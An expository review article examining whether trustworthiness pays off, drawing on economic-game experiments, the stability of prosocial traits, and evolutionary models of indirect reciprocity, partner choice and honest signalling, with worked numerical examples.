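# Does Trustworthiness Pay? Evidence from Evolutionary Biology and Psychology on Reputation, Partner Choice and Success

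## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Honest and generous people give something up. A shopkeeper who hands back an overpayment loses the money, and a villager who helps a neighbour mend a roof loses a day's work. Biologists have long asked how such behaviour could evolve, since natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants and cheats seem to be better off. Two older answers are that helping relatives spreads genes the helper shares, and that helping someone who will return the help benefits the helper too. Since the 1990s, biologists and psychologists have worked out another answer, based on how people choose their spouses, friends, employees and trading partners. If they choose people they can trust, trustworthy people will end up with more or better partnerships, and the benefits may make up for what they lose by behaving well.

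That argument has several parts, and it works as an evolutionary explanation only if all of them hold:

1. People differ in trustworthiness, and the differences last.
2. Others can find out who is trustworthy.
3. Others prefer trustworthy partners when they have a choice.
4. The people they prefer gain more from this than their good conduct costs them.
5. The gain turns into more surviving offspring.

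Researchers usually test one of these links at a time. An experiment in which students choose partners in a game for money can show something about their preferences, and perhaps about profit, but not about how many children people have. An economist who finds that helpful people earn more has evidence of a gain, but not of whether anyone chose them for their helpfulness.

Effects also shrink along a chain of causes. A correlation measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1. If trustworthiness correlates at .5 with a reputation for it, reputation correlates at .5 with the number of partners a person attracts, and trustworthiness is linked to the number of partners only through reputation, then trustworthiness correlates with the number of partners at only .25. One more step of the same strength, from partners to income, reduces the correlation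 to about .13. The correlation between trustworthiness and income can therefore be hard to detect even when each step is fairly strong.

### Terms

Trustworthiness is the tendency to honour trust even when betraying it would bring a short-term gain. Prosociality is the broader tendency to benefit others, and it includes generosity, cooperation and returning favours. Generosity and trustworthiness do not always go together. One neighbour might buy drinks for the whole bar and give to every street collection, but not repay what he borrows. Another might never buy anyone a drink, but people leave her their spare keys and she repays loans on the day she promised. Someone who wants company for an evening might choose the first neighbour, but someone who needs a business partner would do better with the second.

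Researchers do not all separate trustworthiness from related traits in the same way. Kosse and Tincani (2020), in *Prosociality predicts labor market success around the world*, combine altruism, returning favours and trust in other people into a single score of prosociality. Trust is a belief about other people, and someone can hold it without being trustworthy.

Reputation is what others believe about a person's likely behaviour, based on gossip or on watching that person deal with third parties. A lender's knowledge of a borrower from her own loans is experience, and it becomes part of the borrower's reputation when she tells someone else. Because a reputation can be wrong, evidence that people benefit from a good one doesn't show that they benefit from deserving it. Fitness is reproductive success, which researchers usually estimate by the number of surviving offspring. Money and friends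 increase fitness only if they lead to more surviving offspring.

Partner choice means selecting, keeping or leaving partners according to how good they are to deal with. A householder exercises it when she drops a plumber for overcharging and finds another. Partner control means changing an existing partner's behaviour by reward, retaliation or punishment, as when she keeps the same plumber but withholds payment until he corrects the bill. Both can make plumbers honest, but only partner choice gives the honest plumber new customers.

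### Three tests

*The benefits of being seen to help others* (Roberts, Raihani and colleagues, 2021) describes reputation-based partner choice, in which people who see or hear of someone helping then choose the helper for partnerships that benefit both sides. The choosers gain from their choice, whereas in indirect reciprocity an onlooker gives something up to reward help that went to someone else. The process only works if people vary in their ability or willingness to help, helpful acts give onlookers information about this, and people are free to choose their partners.

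Roberts and colleagues require three kinds of evidence to show that reputation-based partner choice is at work. People should help more when potential partners can see what they give. Those who give more should be more likely to be chosen as partners. And those who invest in a reputation and win partners by it should end up with higher net payoffs.

The payoff test is the hardest to pass because it requires a net gain. A helper may lose in the first stage, while building a reputation, and profit in the second. A player who gives away six dollars more than the others and then earns four dollars more from a better partner is still two dollars worse off than they are. A researcher who counted only the later earnings would mistakenly record a success.

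Checking whether people give more when they are watched is a weaker test of the theory than it seems. Roberts and colleagues note that open generosity can seem calculated, and that some people hide their good deeds or decline to help in public, so a failure to give more before an audience would not refute the theory. A rise in giving would not confirm it either, since people may also be afraid of blame. A better test would compare helping before an audience with helping before an audience whose members will later choose partners. Any extra helping in the second case must come from the prospect of being chosen.

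All three tests concern helping. Passing them would show that visible generosity benefits the giver, but we would still need evidence that generous people are also the ones who honour trust. The tests also depend on help now predicting later conduct, which Roberts and colleagues list as an assumption. Most of the direct evidence on that assumption comes from four simple games played for money.

### Four games

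In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide separately whether to cooperate or defect. Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*, gave each player 60 points if both cooperated and 20 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the cooperator got nothing. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does (100 instead of 60, or 20 instead of 0), but two cooperators do better than two defectors. The game measures players' expectations of each other as well as their willingness to cooperate, because a well-meaning player who expects the other to defect may defect too.

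The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Suppose four players have $10 each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally among them. A player gets back only 50 cents for each dollar they contribute. If all four contribute everything, each leaves with $20. If one keeps their $10 while the others contribute everything, that player leaves with $25 and the others with $15. This game also measures cooperation, and players' choices again depend partly on their beliefs about the others.

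The dictator game removes the influence of those beliefs. One player, the dictator, receives 100 points and decides how many to give to a stranger, who has no say. Dictators give away about 30 per cent on average. Most researchers treat the gift as a measure of generosity, though some think it reflects a sense of fairness.

The trust game has two roles, a truster and a trustee. McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018) ran a version in Miami for *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* In one round, each player started with 50 cents. The truster could send any part of this to the trustee, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. If the truster sent everything, the trustee received $1.50 and then decided how much to send back. If the trustee returned half, the truster finished with 75 cents and the trustee with $1.25. If the trustee returned nothing,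 the truster finished with nothing and the trustee with $2.00. Across many experiments, trusters send about half their money and trustees return slightly more than a third of what they receive, so people who trust a stranger roughly break even.

In these games, only the trustee's choice fits the definition of trustworthiness, because the truster's choice shows a willingness to trust. The trustee's choice can also reflect generosity, since a generous person might give money to a stranger who had never trusted them with anything. Experimenters usually have people play anonymously and only once with each partner, so that nobody can earn a reputation and the choices reflect disposition alone.

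### Whether the differences between people last

In an American study, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) had 576 people play the dictator, public goods and trust games. Those who gave in one game tended to give in the others, a general inclination they called the "cooperative phenotype". Willingness to punish formed a separate cluster. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, looked for the same inclination in data on more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. In Norway, giving in the dictator game correlated at .22 with contributions to an unusual public goods game, in which chance excluded one of the three players from the proceeds. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma correlated at .13 with these contributions and hardly correlated with dictator giving (.05). In a separate data set from the other three countries,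 dictator giving and contributions correlated at .21 overall, but more strongly among Americans (.31) than among Swedes (.12) or Austrians (.13).

These associations are real but small. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which for .22 is about 5 per cent. The correlations are small partly because a single choice is a noisy measure of a person. McAuliffe and colleagues had 276 people play six rounds in each role and used a statistical model to remove the noise. Generosity as dictator then correlated at .56 with the share that the same person returned as trustee. This may be the most useful figure in the literature on games for the question of whether trustworthiness pays. The two dispositions share about a third of their variation, so generosity is some evidence of trustworthiness but a poor substitute for measuring it. The study probably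 overstates the overlap, because people played the games in one sitting and for small sums.

Stability over time depends heavily on the measure. Frei and colleagues followed a panel of American online workers from 2015 to 2019, starting with 1,009 people and ending with about 400. Over two years, people's choices correlated at .45 in the dictator game and .33 in the prisoner's dilemma. Scores on the slider measure, which combines six decisions about dividing points with a stranger, were more stable, correlating at .64 over two years and .58 over four. Slider scores taken only a week apart correlate at just .79, so much of the shortfall is measurement noise. Roughly correcting for that noise gives a four-year stability of about .73 for the underlying disposition, close to the figures for ordinary personality traits.

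People in the panel were fairly consistent over time in whether they gave any weight to the other person's benefit, but much less consistent in how much. Someone who wants to avoid wholly selfish partners can therefore rely on a fairly lasting difference between people, but a finer ranking of the others would soon be out of date.

Averages for whole groups can make individuals look steadier than they are. When Reigstad and colleagues returned to their Norwegian players after about four months, those who had given nothing in two games cooperated at a rate of about 30 per cent, against roughly 50 per cent for those who had given something. They also classed 71 per cent of individual responses as highly stable, but their standard was lenient enough to include a person who gave half the first time and four-fifths the second. *The stability of conditional cooperation* notes the same problem in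 an experiment by Volk and colleagues, who measured over five months how far people would cooperate if others did. The proportion of each type barely changed, but nearly half of the participants changed type at least once.

Kosse and Tincani found that prosociality in 607 primary-school children correlated at .45 with their prosociality 16 months later. Other work with the same children showed that a richer social environment raised their prosociality, so lasting differences need not be inborn. Games cannot separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing, and selection can act only on what offspring inherit.

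Long-term evidence on trustworthiness itself is scarcer, as none of these panels tracked the trustee's choice over years. *Variability in repeated economic games* (Safra, Lettinga and colleagues, 2022) followed 275 people through repeated trust games for three weeks, but they always played as trusters, with computer programs as partners. Their willingness to trust varied, while their answers to a questionnaire about trust stayed stable. The closest long-term figure also comes from a questionnaire. Frei and colleagues cite a study of young Australians in which scores for honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity and fair dealing, correlated above .74 over two years. That is high, but it measures the stability of self-reports.

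A disposition that is stable in the laboratory matters to partners only if it also affects behaviour outside it. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, in *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), pooled earlier comparisons of behaviour in games and in the field. They found an average correlation of .14, with about 40 per cent of the correlations statistically significant. In their own experiment the average correlation was close to zero. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of personality traits and behaviour in games and likewise found only modest correlations, between −.18 and .26.

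There are two good reasons to treat these figures with caution. The first, again, is noise. In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (2023), Wang and Navarro-Martinez recorded people's helpful acts every day for two weeks and had them play on seven occasions. The games matched single acts poorly but matched averages over many acts much better. The second is context. In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (2023), the same researchers made a dictator game more like a street collection by giving participants a needy recipient, money they had earned and a face-to-face request. The game then predicted donations to an actual collector far better, but was no better at predicting interest in volunteering. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* describes a similar contrast in small-scale societies,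 where anonymous games had matched everyday cooperation badly but a game adapted to local ways of sharing matched it.

The choice of behaviour to compare with each game also matters. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, reviewed 52 papers in leading economics journals to see which real-world settings the researchers thought their games represented. Several linked the dictator game to charity, but none linked the trust game to it. The settings they named for the trust game were mostly working relations, households and politics. Donations are therefore a poor test of whether trustees' behaviour in the game predicts their behaviour outside it.

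Ratings by people who know the player are a better benchmark, and McAuliffe and colleagues found a modest connection with them. The share that trustees returned correlated at .22 with how trustworthy their friends and relatives rated them, but almost not at all (.02) with how trustworthy they rated themselves. The shared component of a person's choices across all the games predicted the friends' and relatives' ratings at .33, and at .24 when 200 of the participants came back at least a week later. Dictator giving had no detectable relation to the altruism that friends and relatives reported. Participants chose these informants themselves, and the average trustworthiness rating was 4.04 out of 5, which left little room for differences to show.

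## Models of cooperation when partners can be chosen

Even if some people are consistently more trustworthy than others, natural selection will favour them only if they gain more from their conduct than they lose by it. Biologists use evolutionary models, most of them computer simulations, to work out when this could happen. Each simulated individual has a strategy, a fixed rule such as "always cooperate" or "help only those who have helped others". Individuals meet, play a game and collect points. Those with more points leave more offspring, who inherit their strategy, and occasionally a mutation replaces one strategy with another. A strategy is stable if, once everyone uses it, no rare newcomer with a different strategy can do better.

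### Indirect reciprocity

In 1989, Boyd and Richerson modelled indirect reciprocity as a loop of people who each pass help on until it returns to the original giver. They concluded that indirect reciprocity was unlikely to work unless the loops were small, closed and long-lasting. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (1998), Nowak and Sigmund replaced the loop with a public record of each person's past behaviour.

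Their players play a donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. If the donor refuses, neither gets anything. Every player has an image score, which starts at zero, goes up by one when the player helps and goes down by one when the player refuses. Each player's strategy is a threshold, and as a donor it helps anyone whose score is at least that high. In one simulation, 100 players began with a random mix of thresholds, ranging from helping everybody to helping nobody, and the benefit of help was ten times its cost. After 166 generations, all the players had a threshold of zero, so a donor helped any recipient that had helped at least as often as it had refused. The same two players hardly ever met twice, which rules out direct repayment as the explanation.

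Everyone in that simulation knew everyone else's score. Nowak and Sigmund also solved a simpler version with pencil and paper, in which players know the scores of only a fraction *q* of the others and give the rest the benefit of the doubt. Cooperation can then be stable only if

*q* > *c*/*b*

Suppose a donor is surrounded by people who help only those with a good record. If she refuses to help, she saves *c*. When she later needs help, a fraction *q* of the people she might ask know what she did and turn her down, so on average she loses *qb*. Helping leaves her better off only if *qb* is greater than *c*. If help costs $1 and is worth $4 to the person who gets it, more than a quarter of the people she might ask must know what she did.

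Players must also interact often enough for a bad record to harm them. The average number of rounds in a lifetime has to exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*). In the $1 and $4 example, the threshold is 3 rounds if players know half of the reputations, but 11 rounds if they know only 30 per cent. Cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups. When about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act, cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population on average in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100.

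Cooperation did not last in these simulations once Nowak and Sigmund allowed mutations, even when everyone knew every score. The populations cycled endlessly between cooperation and defection. Players who helped only those with good scores drove out the defectors. With almost no one left to refuse, players who helped everyone did just as well and could become common by chance. New defectors could then exploit them and spread.

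Image scoring also penalises the people who enforce it. Suppose Anna meets Ben, who has refused to help everyone he has met. If she turns him down, onlookers record a refusal and her own score falls, so she may get less help later. She would protect her reputation better by helping him. But if everyone reasons like this, Ben does as well as anybody.

Robert Sugden had already described a rule in 1986 that avoids Anna's dilemma. As *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* explains, everyone starts in good standing and loses it by failing to help someone else in good standing. Refusing to help someone who has lost their good standing does not harm one's own. When Ohtsuki and Iwasa compared several such rules, standing strategies did better than scoring strategies in most cases.

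Later theorists have proposed stricter and milder versions. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) favours a rule under which Anna would gain a good reputation by refusing Ben and a bad one by helping him. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) suggests that onlookers should leave her reputation unchanged, whatever she does to him. It also notes that theorists do not agree on which rule works best.

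All these repairs require more information. To judge Anna's refusal, an onlooker has to know Ben's reputation as well as hers. Roberts and colleagues report that experiments have had mixed results on whether people make this distinction.

### Letting donors choose

Another solution is to let donors avoid partners with bad records. Roberts (2015) tested this in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*. Donors still judged others by a simple image score, based on a player's last act, but they could pass over candidates until they found one with a good record. In groups of 100, where help gave the recipient twice what the donor gave up, donors who could choose helped 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent for those who were assigned a partner. The standing rule without choice produced 85 per cent, and combining it with choice did no better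 than choice alone.

The difference came from who received the help. On a scale from −1 to 1, recipients' average image score was 0.92 when donors chose them and −0.13 when the program assigned them, so donors barely discriminated when recipients were assigned.

In those runs, donors could reject partners without penalty, and every strategy that ever helped included partner choice. When Roberts let choosiness evolve as a separate trait, about half of the population became choosy and cooperation averaged 88 per cent. He then made each rejection halve a donor's chance of playing at all. Cooperation still averaged 80 per cent, with 43 per cent of players choosy. In groups of four, where donors had few partners to choose from, cooperation fell to 71 per cent even without this penalty.

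### When the chooser gains too

Donors in Roberts's model still give something up each time they help, whereas someone who picks a reliable business partner benefits from the choice. *Why humans might help strangers* points out that the chooser need not give up anything to reward the helper, because being chosen can be reward enough. This removes the temptation that makes indirect reciprocity fragile, which is to keep one's resources instead of using them to reward good conduct.

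Being chosen as a partner can also reward a wider range of helpful acts than indirect reciprocity can. In indirect reciprocity, people have to help those who have helped others and refuse those who have not. Roberts and colleagues argue that this cannot explain gifts to charity, because the giver cannot make them depend on whether the recipient has ever given anything. Someone looking for a partner can still learn from such a gift, because it suggests something about the giver's future value.

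In the early 1990s Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein developed biological market theory, a general theory of partner choice. It treats cooperation as trade between individuals who have different things to offer. Hammerstein and Noë (2016) stress in *Biological trade and markets* that a deal can benefit both sides and still not happen. A baker might profit from buying a miller's flour but refuse it because another miller charges less. What each trader can get therefore depends on the other's alternatives and on how many competitors offer the same thing. The threat of switching partners also gives existing partners a reason to cooperate, so partner choice brings some partner control.

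Hammerstein and Noë warn against applying the classic economic model of a market to biology. That model assumes that buyers and sellers can enforce their contracts and that the price settles where supply equals demand. Organisms have no courts, so trade between them has to be in each trader's own interest at every stage. They describe a model by Wyatt and colleagues of plants that swap carbon for phosphorus with fungi on their roots. In the model, trade could persist if each individual shared its goods among its partners in proportion to what it got from them, provided each also had enough competitors of its own kind.

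On this reasoning, trustworthiness should bring greater rewards when it is scarce. An honest bookkeeper in a town full of crooked ones can charge a high fee. If the other bookkeepers are honest too, she can charge only the going rate, though she would still lose her clients if she cheated them.

Competition between suppliers can also push up the amount they offer. Gilbert Roberts described this in 1998 as competitive altruism, and Roberts and colleagues now call it competitive helping. If people choose the most helpful partner they can find, a person has to help more than their rivals to be chosen. Suppose two farmers want the same neighbour as a partner, and the partnership would be worth $10 more to either of them than the next best one. If one gives $2 to the village feast, the other can win by giving $3, and they can keep outbidding each other until their gifts approach $10. Each higher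 bid leaves the winner with less profit, and the loser gave money too. Competition for partners can therefore produce a great deal of generosity without making generous people much better off.

### How choosiness and cooperation rise together

None of this explains why anyone would be choosy to begin with. There is nobody worth choosing if everyone is uncooperative, and cooperation earns no reward unless others are choosy. *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation* (McNamara, Barta and colleagues, 2008) used simulations to show how a population can move out of this state.

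Each individual in their model inherits a level of cooperativeness, which is the effort it puts into producing benefits for its partner, and a level of choosiness, which is the least cooperativeness it will accept from a partner. Neither trait changes during life, so nobody retaliates or learns to behave better. According to Yam's *Choosiness for Cooperation*, pairs receive a payoff based on both partners' effort, though each does best if the other does most of the work. They can then stay together or separate, and those who separate get new partners at random. Finding a new partner reduces an individual's payoff, so individuals whose partners keep leaving them lose more than those who stay together.

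Mutation first makes some individuals slightly more cooperative than the rest. A few others are choosy, leaving lazy partners and sometimes finding better ones. Once enough individuals are choosy, lazy ones repeatedly lose their partners, and each search for a new one reduces their fitness. Cooperative individuals then leave more offspring. As they become more common, good partners become easier to find, so individuals benefit from demanding more. These higher demands favour individuals who are even more cooperative.

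According to the University of Bristol's *Why it pays to be choosy*, a summary of the study, leaving a partner is worthwhile only if better partners are available and there is enough time left to benefit from one. How much time is enough depends on how many points you lose by searching and how much better the new partner is. Suppose, for example, that a cooperative partner brings you 3 points a round and a lazy one 1 point, that half of the available partners are of each type, and that each search uses up 4 points. If you have a lazy partner, you will need two searches on average to find a cooperative one. You will lose 8 points and then gain 2 points a round, so leaving is worthwhile if the new partnership lasts more than 4 rounds. If good and bad partners differ by only 0.2 points a round, it has to last more than 40.

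McNamara and colleagues found that the eventual level of cooperation depended critically on how much variation mutation maintained. If selection made everyone equally cooperative, anyone who left a partner would have to search for another, only to find one just like the last. Choosiness would then bring no benefit, and lazy individuals would no longer lose their partners. Biologists therefore cannot take the supply of bad partners for granted, because partner choice selects against them even though it depends on them. In laboratory panels, people showed lasting differences in whether they gave any weight to a stranger's benefit, which suggests that humans vary in the way the model needs, at least between selfish people and the rest.

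*On the evolutionary origins of equity* models what individuals lose by searching differently, by varying how quickly they meet new partners and how quickly partnerships end. Individuals should be picky when meetings are frequent and partnerships last, but should accept almost anyone when meetings are rare and partnerships short, because they would then lose more by waiting than they could gain from a better partner.

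### Strangers who can leave

Individuals in McNamara's model cannot change their behaviour, so a partner who cooperates today will cooperate tomorrow. Real people, however, can cooperate until it suits them to cheat, and then disappear. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) examines whether cooperation can evolve among strangers who are free to do this. Players meet in pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner *b* points. After any round, either player can leave for a random new partner, who knows nothing about that player's past behaviour. Some pairs also split up by chance, and *δ* (delta) is the probability that this does not happen to a pair in a given round.

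The option to leave creates an opening for cheats. When *b* = 3, two cooperators each earn 2 points a round. If everyone cooperates from the first meeting, a cheat can defect at once, leave, and do the same to the next person, earning 3 points a round for life. A population that trusts strangers immediately therefore cannot be stable. It could be stable if partners were unable to leave, because the victim could stop cooperating and the cheat would then earn less in later rounds.

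Graser and colleagues describe a defence that earlier theorists had worked out. Both partners defect at the start of every new relationship and cooperate only if they are still together afterwards. This opening is called the trust-building phase, although neither partner cooperates during it. By staying, each gives up the chance to try someone else.

With *b* = 3 and *δ* = 0.8, a single round of initial defection is enough to make cheating unprofitable. A fifth of the cooperative pairs are in their first round and earn nothing, while the others earn 2 points each, so cooperators average 1.6 points a round. A cheat who sits through the first round and then betrays a partner who has begun to cooperate averages only about 1.3, because he spends more of his time in first rounds. If partnerships are shorter, with *δ* = 0.4, the cheat does better than the cooperators (0.86 against 0.80). Adding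 a second round of defection makes cheating unprofitable again, but it cuts the cooperators' average to 0.32. When partnerships are short, strangers can therefore protect themselves only by giving up most of what they could gain by cooperating.

Despite these problems, Graser and colleagues found that the option to leave increased cooperation. They ran simulations for values of *b* from 1 to 6 and of *δ* from 0.01 to 0.95, each time with and without the option. Cooperation was never lower with it, and averaged over all the combinations it was 42 per cent higher in relative terms. The researchers caution against reading much into the exact figure, because it depends on the highest benefit they simulated. It would have been larger if they had stopped at a benefit of 5, and somewhat smaller if they had gone up to 7.

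Part of the increase came from sorting. Cooperators stay with each other and leave defectors, so defectors are overrepresented among players looking for a partner and mostly end up with one another. Leaving a defector also frees it to exploit someone else, so while defectors are rare, staying and defecting in return reduces their earnings more. But in every situation from which cooperation went on to win, players who left defectors did better than players who stayed and defected in return.

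The option to leave also helped populations recover after cooperation had collapsed, which happened regularly in both sets of simulations. Suppose everyone always defects. A mutant that defects and then leaves does no worse than the others, because any new partner will also defect, so its descendants may take over by chance. Suppose a new mutant then appears that defects once, stays, and cooperates if its partner has stayed too. Since everyone else leaves, it cooperates only with its own kind and can spread.

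So partner choice can support cooperation even when nobody has a reputation. Graser and colleagues think its effect might be larger if players learned something about a new partner's past.

### Help that nobody sees

People who can leave a partner who cheats can also leave one who is in trouble. Barclay (2025) models this problem in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, using the idea of a stake, which is the benefit one individual gets from another's continued wellbeing. If your business partner brings in half of the income, for example, you have a reason to pay for her medical treatment even if no one ever finds out that you paid, because you want her back at work.

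In Barclay's model, two individuals are cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when one of them gets into difficulty and may become unavailable through illness, injury or bankruptcy, for instance. The other can help, and a third party is present who might serve as a replacement. The symbols are:

- *b* is the benefit a player receives in each round from a partner's cooperation, and *c* is the cost of cooperating in return, so mutual cooperation is worth *b* − *c* a round.
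- *w* is the probability that the partner remains available for another round. A partnership lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average.
- *a* is the one-off cost of helping the partner in difficulty.
- Δ*w* is the amount by which this help raises the probability that the partner remains available.
- *f* is the probability that a player who loses a partner can cooperate with the third party instead.

Help that nobody observes pays when

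(1 − *f*) × Δ*w*/(1 − *w*) × (*b* − *c*) > *a*

If *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.5, the partnership will last two rounds on average and bring in 2 points a round, so the partner is worth 4 points. Suppose helping the partner takes 0.8 points and raises the partner's chance of remaining available by 0.3. When no replacement can be found, the help is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points, so a self-interested player helps. If a player who loses the partner has an even chance of finding someone just as good (*f* = 0.5), the help is worth half as much, 0.6 points, and a self-interested player does not help.

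When others are watching, a refusal can also damage a reputation. Barclay uses *d* for the probability that the partner and the third party treat a refusal to help as a defection and stop cooperating with the person who refused. Help that they observe pays when

[*f* × (*d*(1 − *w*) − Δ*w*) + *dw* + Δ*w*] × (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *a*

With the same numbers as before, the value of helping, before its cost, comes out as follows.

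| Who sees the help, and how they judge a refusal | No replacement (*f* = 0) | Replacement half the time (*f* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees it | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Others see it and hold a refusal against the person 30 per cent of the time (*d* = 0.3) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Others see it and always hold a refusal against the person (*d* = 1) | 3.2 | 3.6 |

In the bottom row, a player who refuses loses all future cooperation. A player who helps has a 0.8 chance of keeping a partner worth 4 points, for an expected value of 3.2. If that partner is lost anyway, a possible replacement has seen the help and will cooperate, which adds 0.4 to the expected value when *f* is 0.5. Partner choice makes helping more worthwhile in this row. In the middle row it makes helping less worthwhile, even though others are watching, because they seldom hold a refusal against anyone. The effect changes direction where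 *d* equals Δ*w*/(1 − *w*), which is 0.6 in this example.

In the model, being watched always increased the benefit of helping, but the freedom to change partners could either increase or decrease it. Studies that change both at once cannot separate the two effects.

Barclay's model suggests that a society in which people change partners easily could have plenty of visible cooperation but little loyalty to a partner in serious trouble. This matters for trustworthiness, which includes honouring trust when nobody would find out. As tentative support for the prediction, Barclay cites a survey in the United States and Japan by Horita and colleagues. Where people could change their relationships easily, they trusted others in general more but were not closer to their friends. In Barclay's own experiments with Pleasant, people were also less willing to rescue a cooperative partner when a good alternative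 was available.

The main version of the model has one alternative partner, who is as good as the current one. The effect is weaker when the current partner is much better than the alternatives, or when someone would lose a lot by switching because of a shared home, a contract or secrets they have told each other. In both cases, the person keeps a large stake in their partner. The effect is also weaker if people can cooperate with several partners at once, because a newcomer then adds to the existing partner instead of replacing them, and partner choice does more good overall.

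### What the models establish

Models like these can show that a process is possible and under what conditions. Earlier theorists had already shown, for instance, that cooperation among strangers can survive when partners are free to leave, and the simulations by Graser and colleagues show that this freedom can even raise the average level of cooperation. But the 42 per cent is an average over a grid of invented environments, most of which may never have existed, so it doesn't measure how much human cooperation is due to partner choice. The models also assume that offspring inherit their parents' strategies and that individuals with more points have more offspring, which are the assumptions hardest to check in people.

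The models are therefore mainly useful for identifying conditions that researchers can look for: how many people know a given person's reputation, how much potential partners differ, how long partnerships last, how hard it is to find a new partner, and whether onlookers think worse of someone who refuses to help. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection are calibrated by estimates* notes that theorists have mostly worked at two extremes. In some models individuals have at most one possible partner, and in others they have many and can switch without difficulty. Neither situation was common in human evolution. Hunter-gatherers can usually forage alone or with relatives if a partner proves unreliable, but they have never had an unlimited supply of new partners.

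## Models of how a good reputation can be believed

If people choose partners who seem trustworthy, cheats benefit from seeming trustworthy too. A swindler can buy people drinks and give to charity until somebody trusts him with money. Once enough cheats do this, generosity is no longer evidence of trustworthiness, and people have no reason to choose partners by it. Partner choice can therefore reward trustworthiness only if trustworthy people can do something that cheats would not find worth copying. Biologists call such an act an honest signal.

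### Why cost alone does not make a signal honest

In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals are reliable because they are a burden to the animal that sends them. In his view, a peacock's train shows that the bird is strong because the train is hard to carry. He called such signals handicaps. The idea became the standard textbook explanation after 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to confirm it.

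Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, argue that Grafen misinterpreted his own model. In that model, a weak male who displays as much as a strong one loses more in survival than he gains in matings. Weak males therefore do best with a modest display, so females can believe what they see. The signal stays honest because bluffing would leave a weak male worse off, and other models show that this can hold even when honest signallers lose nothing by signalling.

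Burning a banknote in front of a prospective business partner doesn't show that a man is honest, because a swindler who expects to take more than its value from the partner can burn one too. An honest person can easily get a reference from a former partner, while a swindler would have to forge one. Számadó and his co-authors want biologists to abandon the term "costly signalling". Some who still use it mean the cost of faking a signal, so the dispute is partly about words.

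### An act that separates honest partners from cheats

Take the partnership used to illustrate Barclay's model, in which each round brings *b* = 3 points and costs *c* = 1, but let it last five rounds on average instead of two (*w* = 0.8). To a trustworthy person it is then worth

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) = (3 − 1)/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points

A cheat takes 3 points in the first round and gives nothing back, and the partner leaves.

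Now suppose that a generous act in public raises the chance that someone will choose you by 0.3. The act is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 points to a trustworthy person and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points to a cheat. If it uses up 2 points, a trustworthy person gains 1 point overall and a cheat loses 1.1, so onlookers can take generosity as a sign of trustworthiness. The same is true for any amount between 0.9 and 3.0. An act that uses up only 0.5 points is worthwhile for everyone, so onlookers learn nothing from it, and one that uses up 4 is worthwhile for nobody.

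A trustworthy person and a cheat give up the same amount to perform the act, but only the trustworthy person gets enough in return. Whether this holds depends on how long partnerships last and how many people a cheat can exploit.

| Situation | Value of the act to a trustworthy person | Value to a cheat | Costs that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-round partnerships, one victim | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
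| Two-round partnerships, one victim | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Five-round partnerships, three victims | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 to 3.0 |
| Five-round partnerships, four victims | 3.0 | 3.6 | None |

If *w* is below *c*/*b*, which is a third here, partnerships last less than one and a half rounds on average. A partnership is then worth less than the 3 points a cheat can take immediately, so no act can distinguish trustworthy partners from cheats.

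A cheat who moves on to new victims benefits from the same generous act several times, as long as they have heard about the act but not about his betrayals. With four victims, he benefits more from it than a trustworthy person does. If performing it meant giving up 3.2 points, only cheats would find it worthwhile, and onlookers ought to distrust anyone who did it. For a good reputation to be believable, news of betrayals therefore has to travel about as well as news of good deeds.

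The cheat in this example oddly takes 3 points when he could have had 10 by cooperating. Theorists have explained such behaviour in several ways, and what people can learn from a generous act depends on which explanation is right.

### What a generous act reveals

Some people may do less for others because they are less able. Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001), in *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, modelled a group whose members can each provide something that benefits all the others, at a lower cost to able people than to the rest. Each member then picks an ally. If only the able provide the benefit, they divide all the alliances among themselves, so each gets more when able people are scarce. Let *s* be the value of having one other member pick you, and *p* the proportion of able people. Each provider can expect *s*/*p*, and the signal is honest if

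cost to a less able person > *s*/*p* > cost to an able person

Suppose *s* is 2 points, and able people lose 5 points by providing the benefit while others lose 10. If a quarter of the group is able, each provider can expect a reward of 8 points, so only able people provide the benefit. If half are able, the expected reward falls to 4 points and nobody provides it. If a tenth are able, the expected reward rises to 20 points and the others provide it too.

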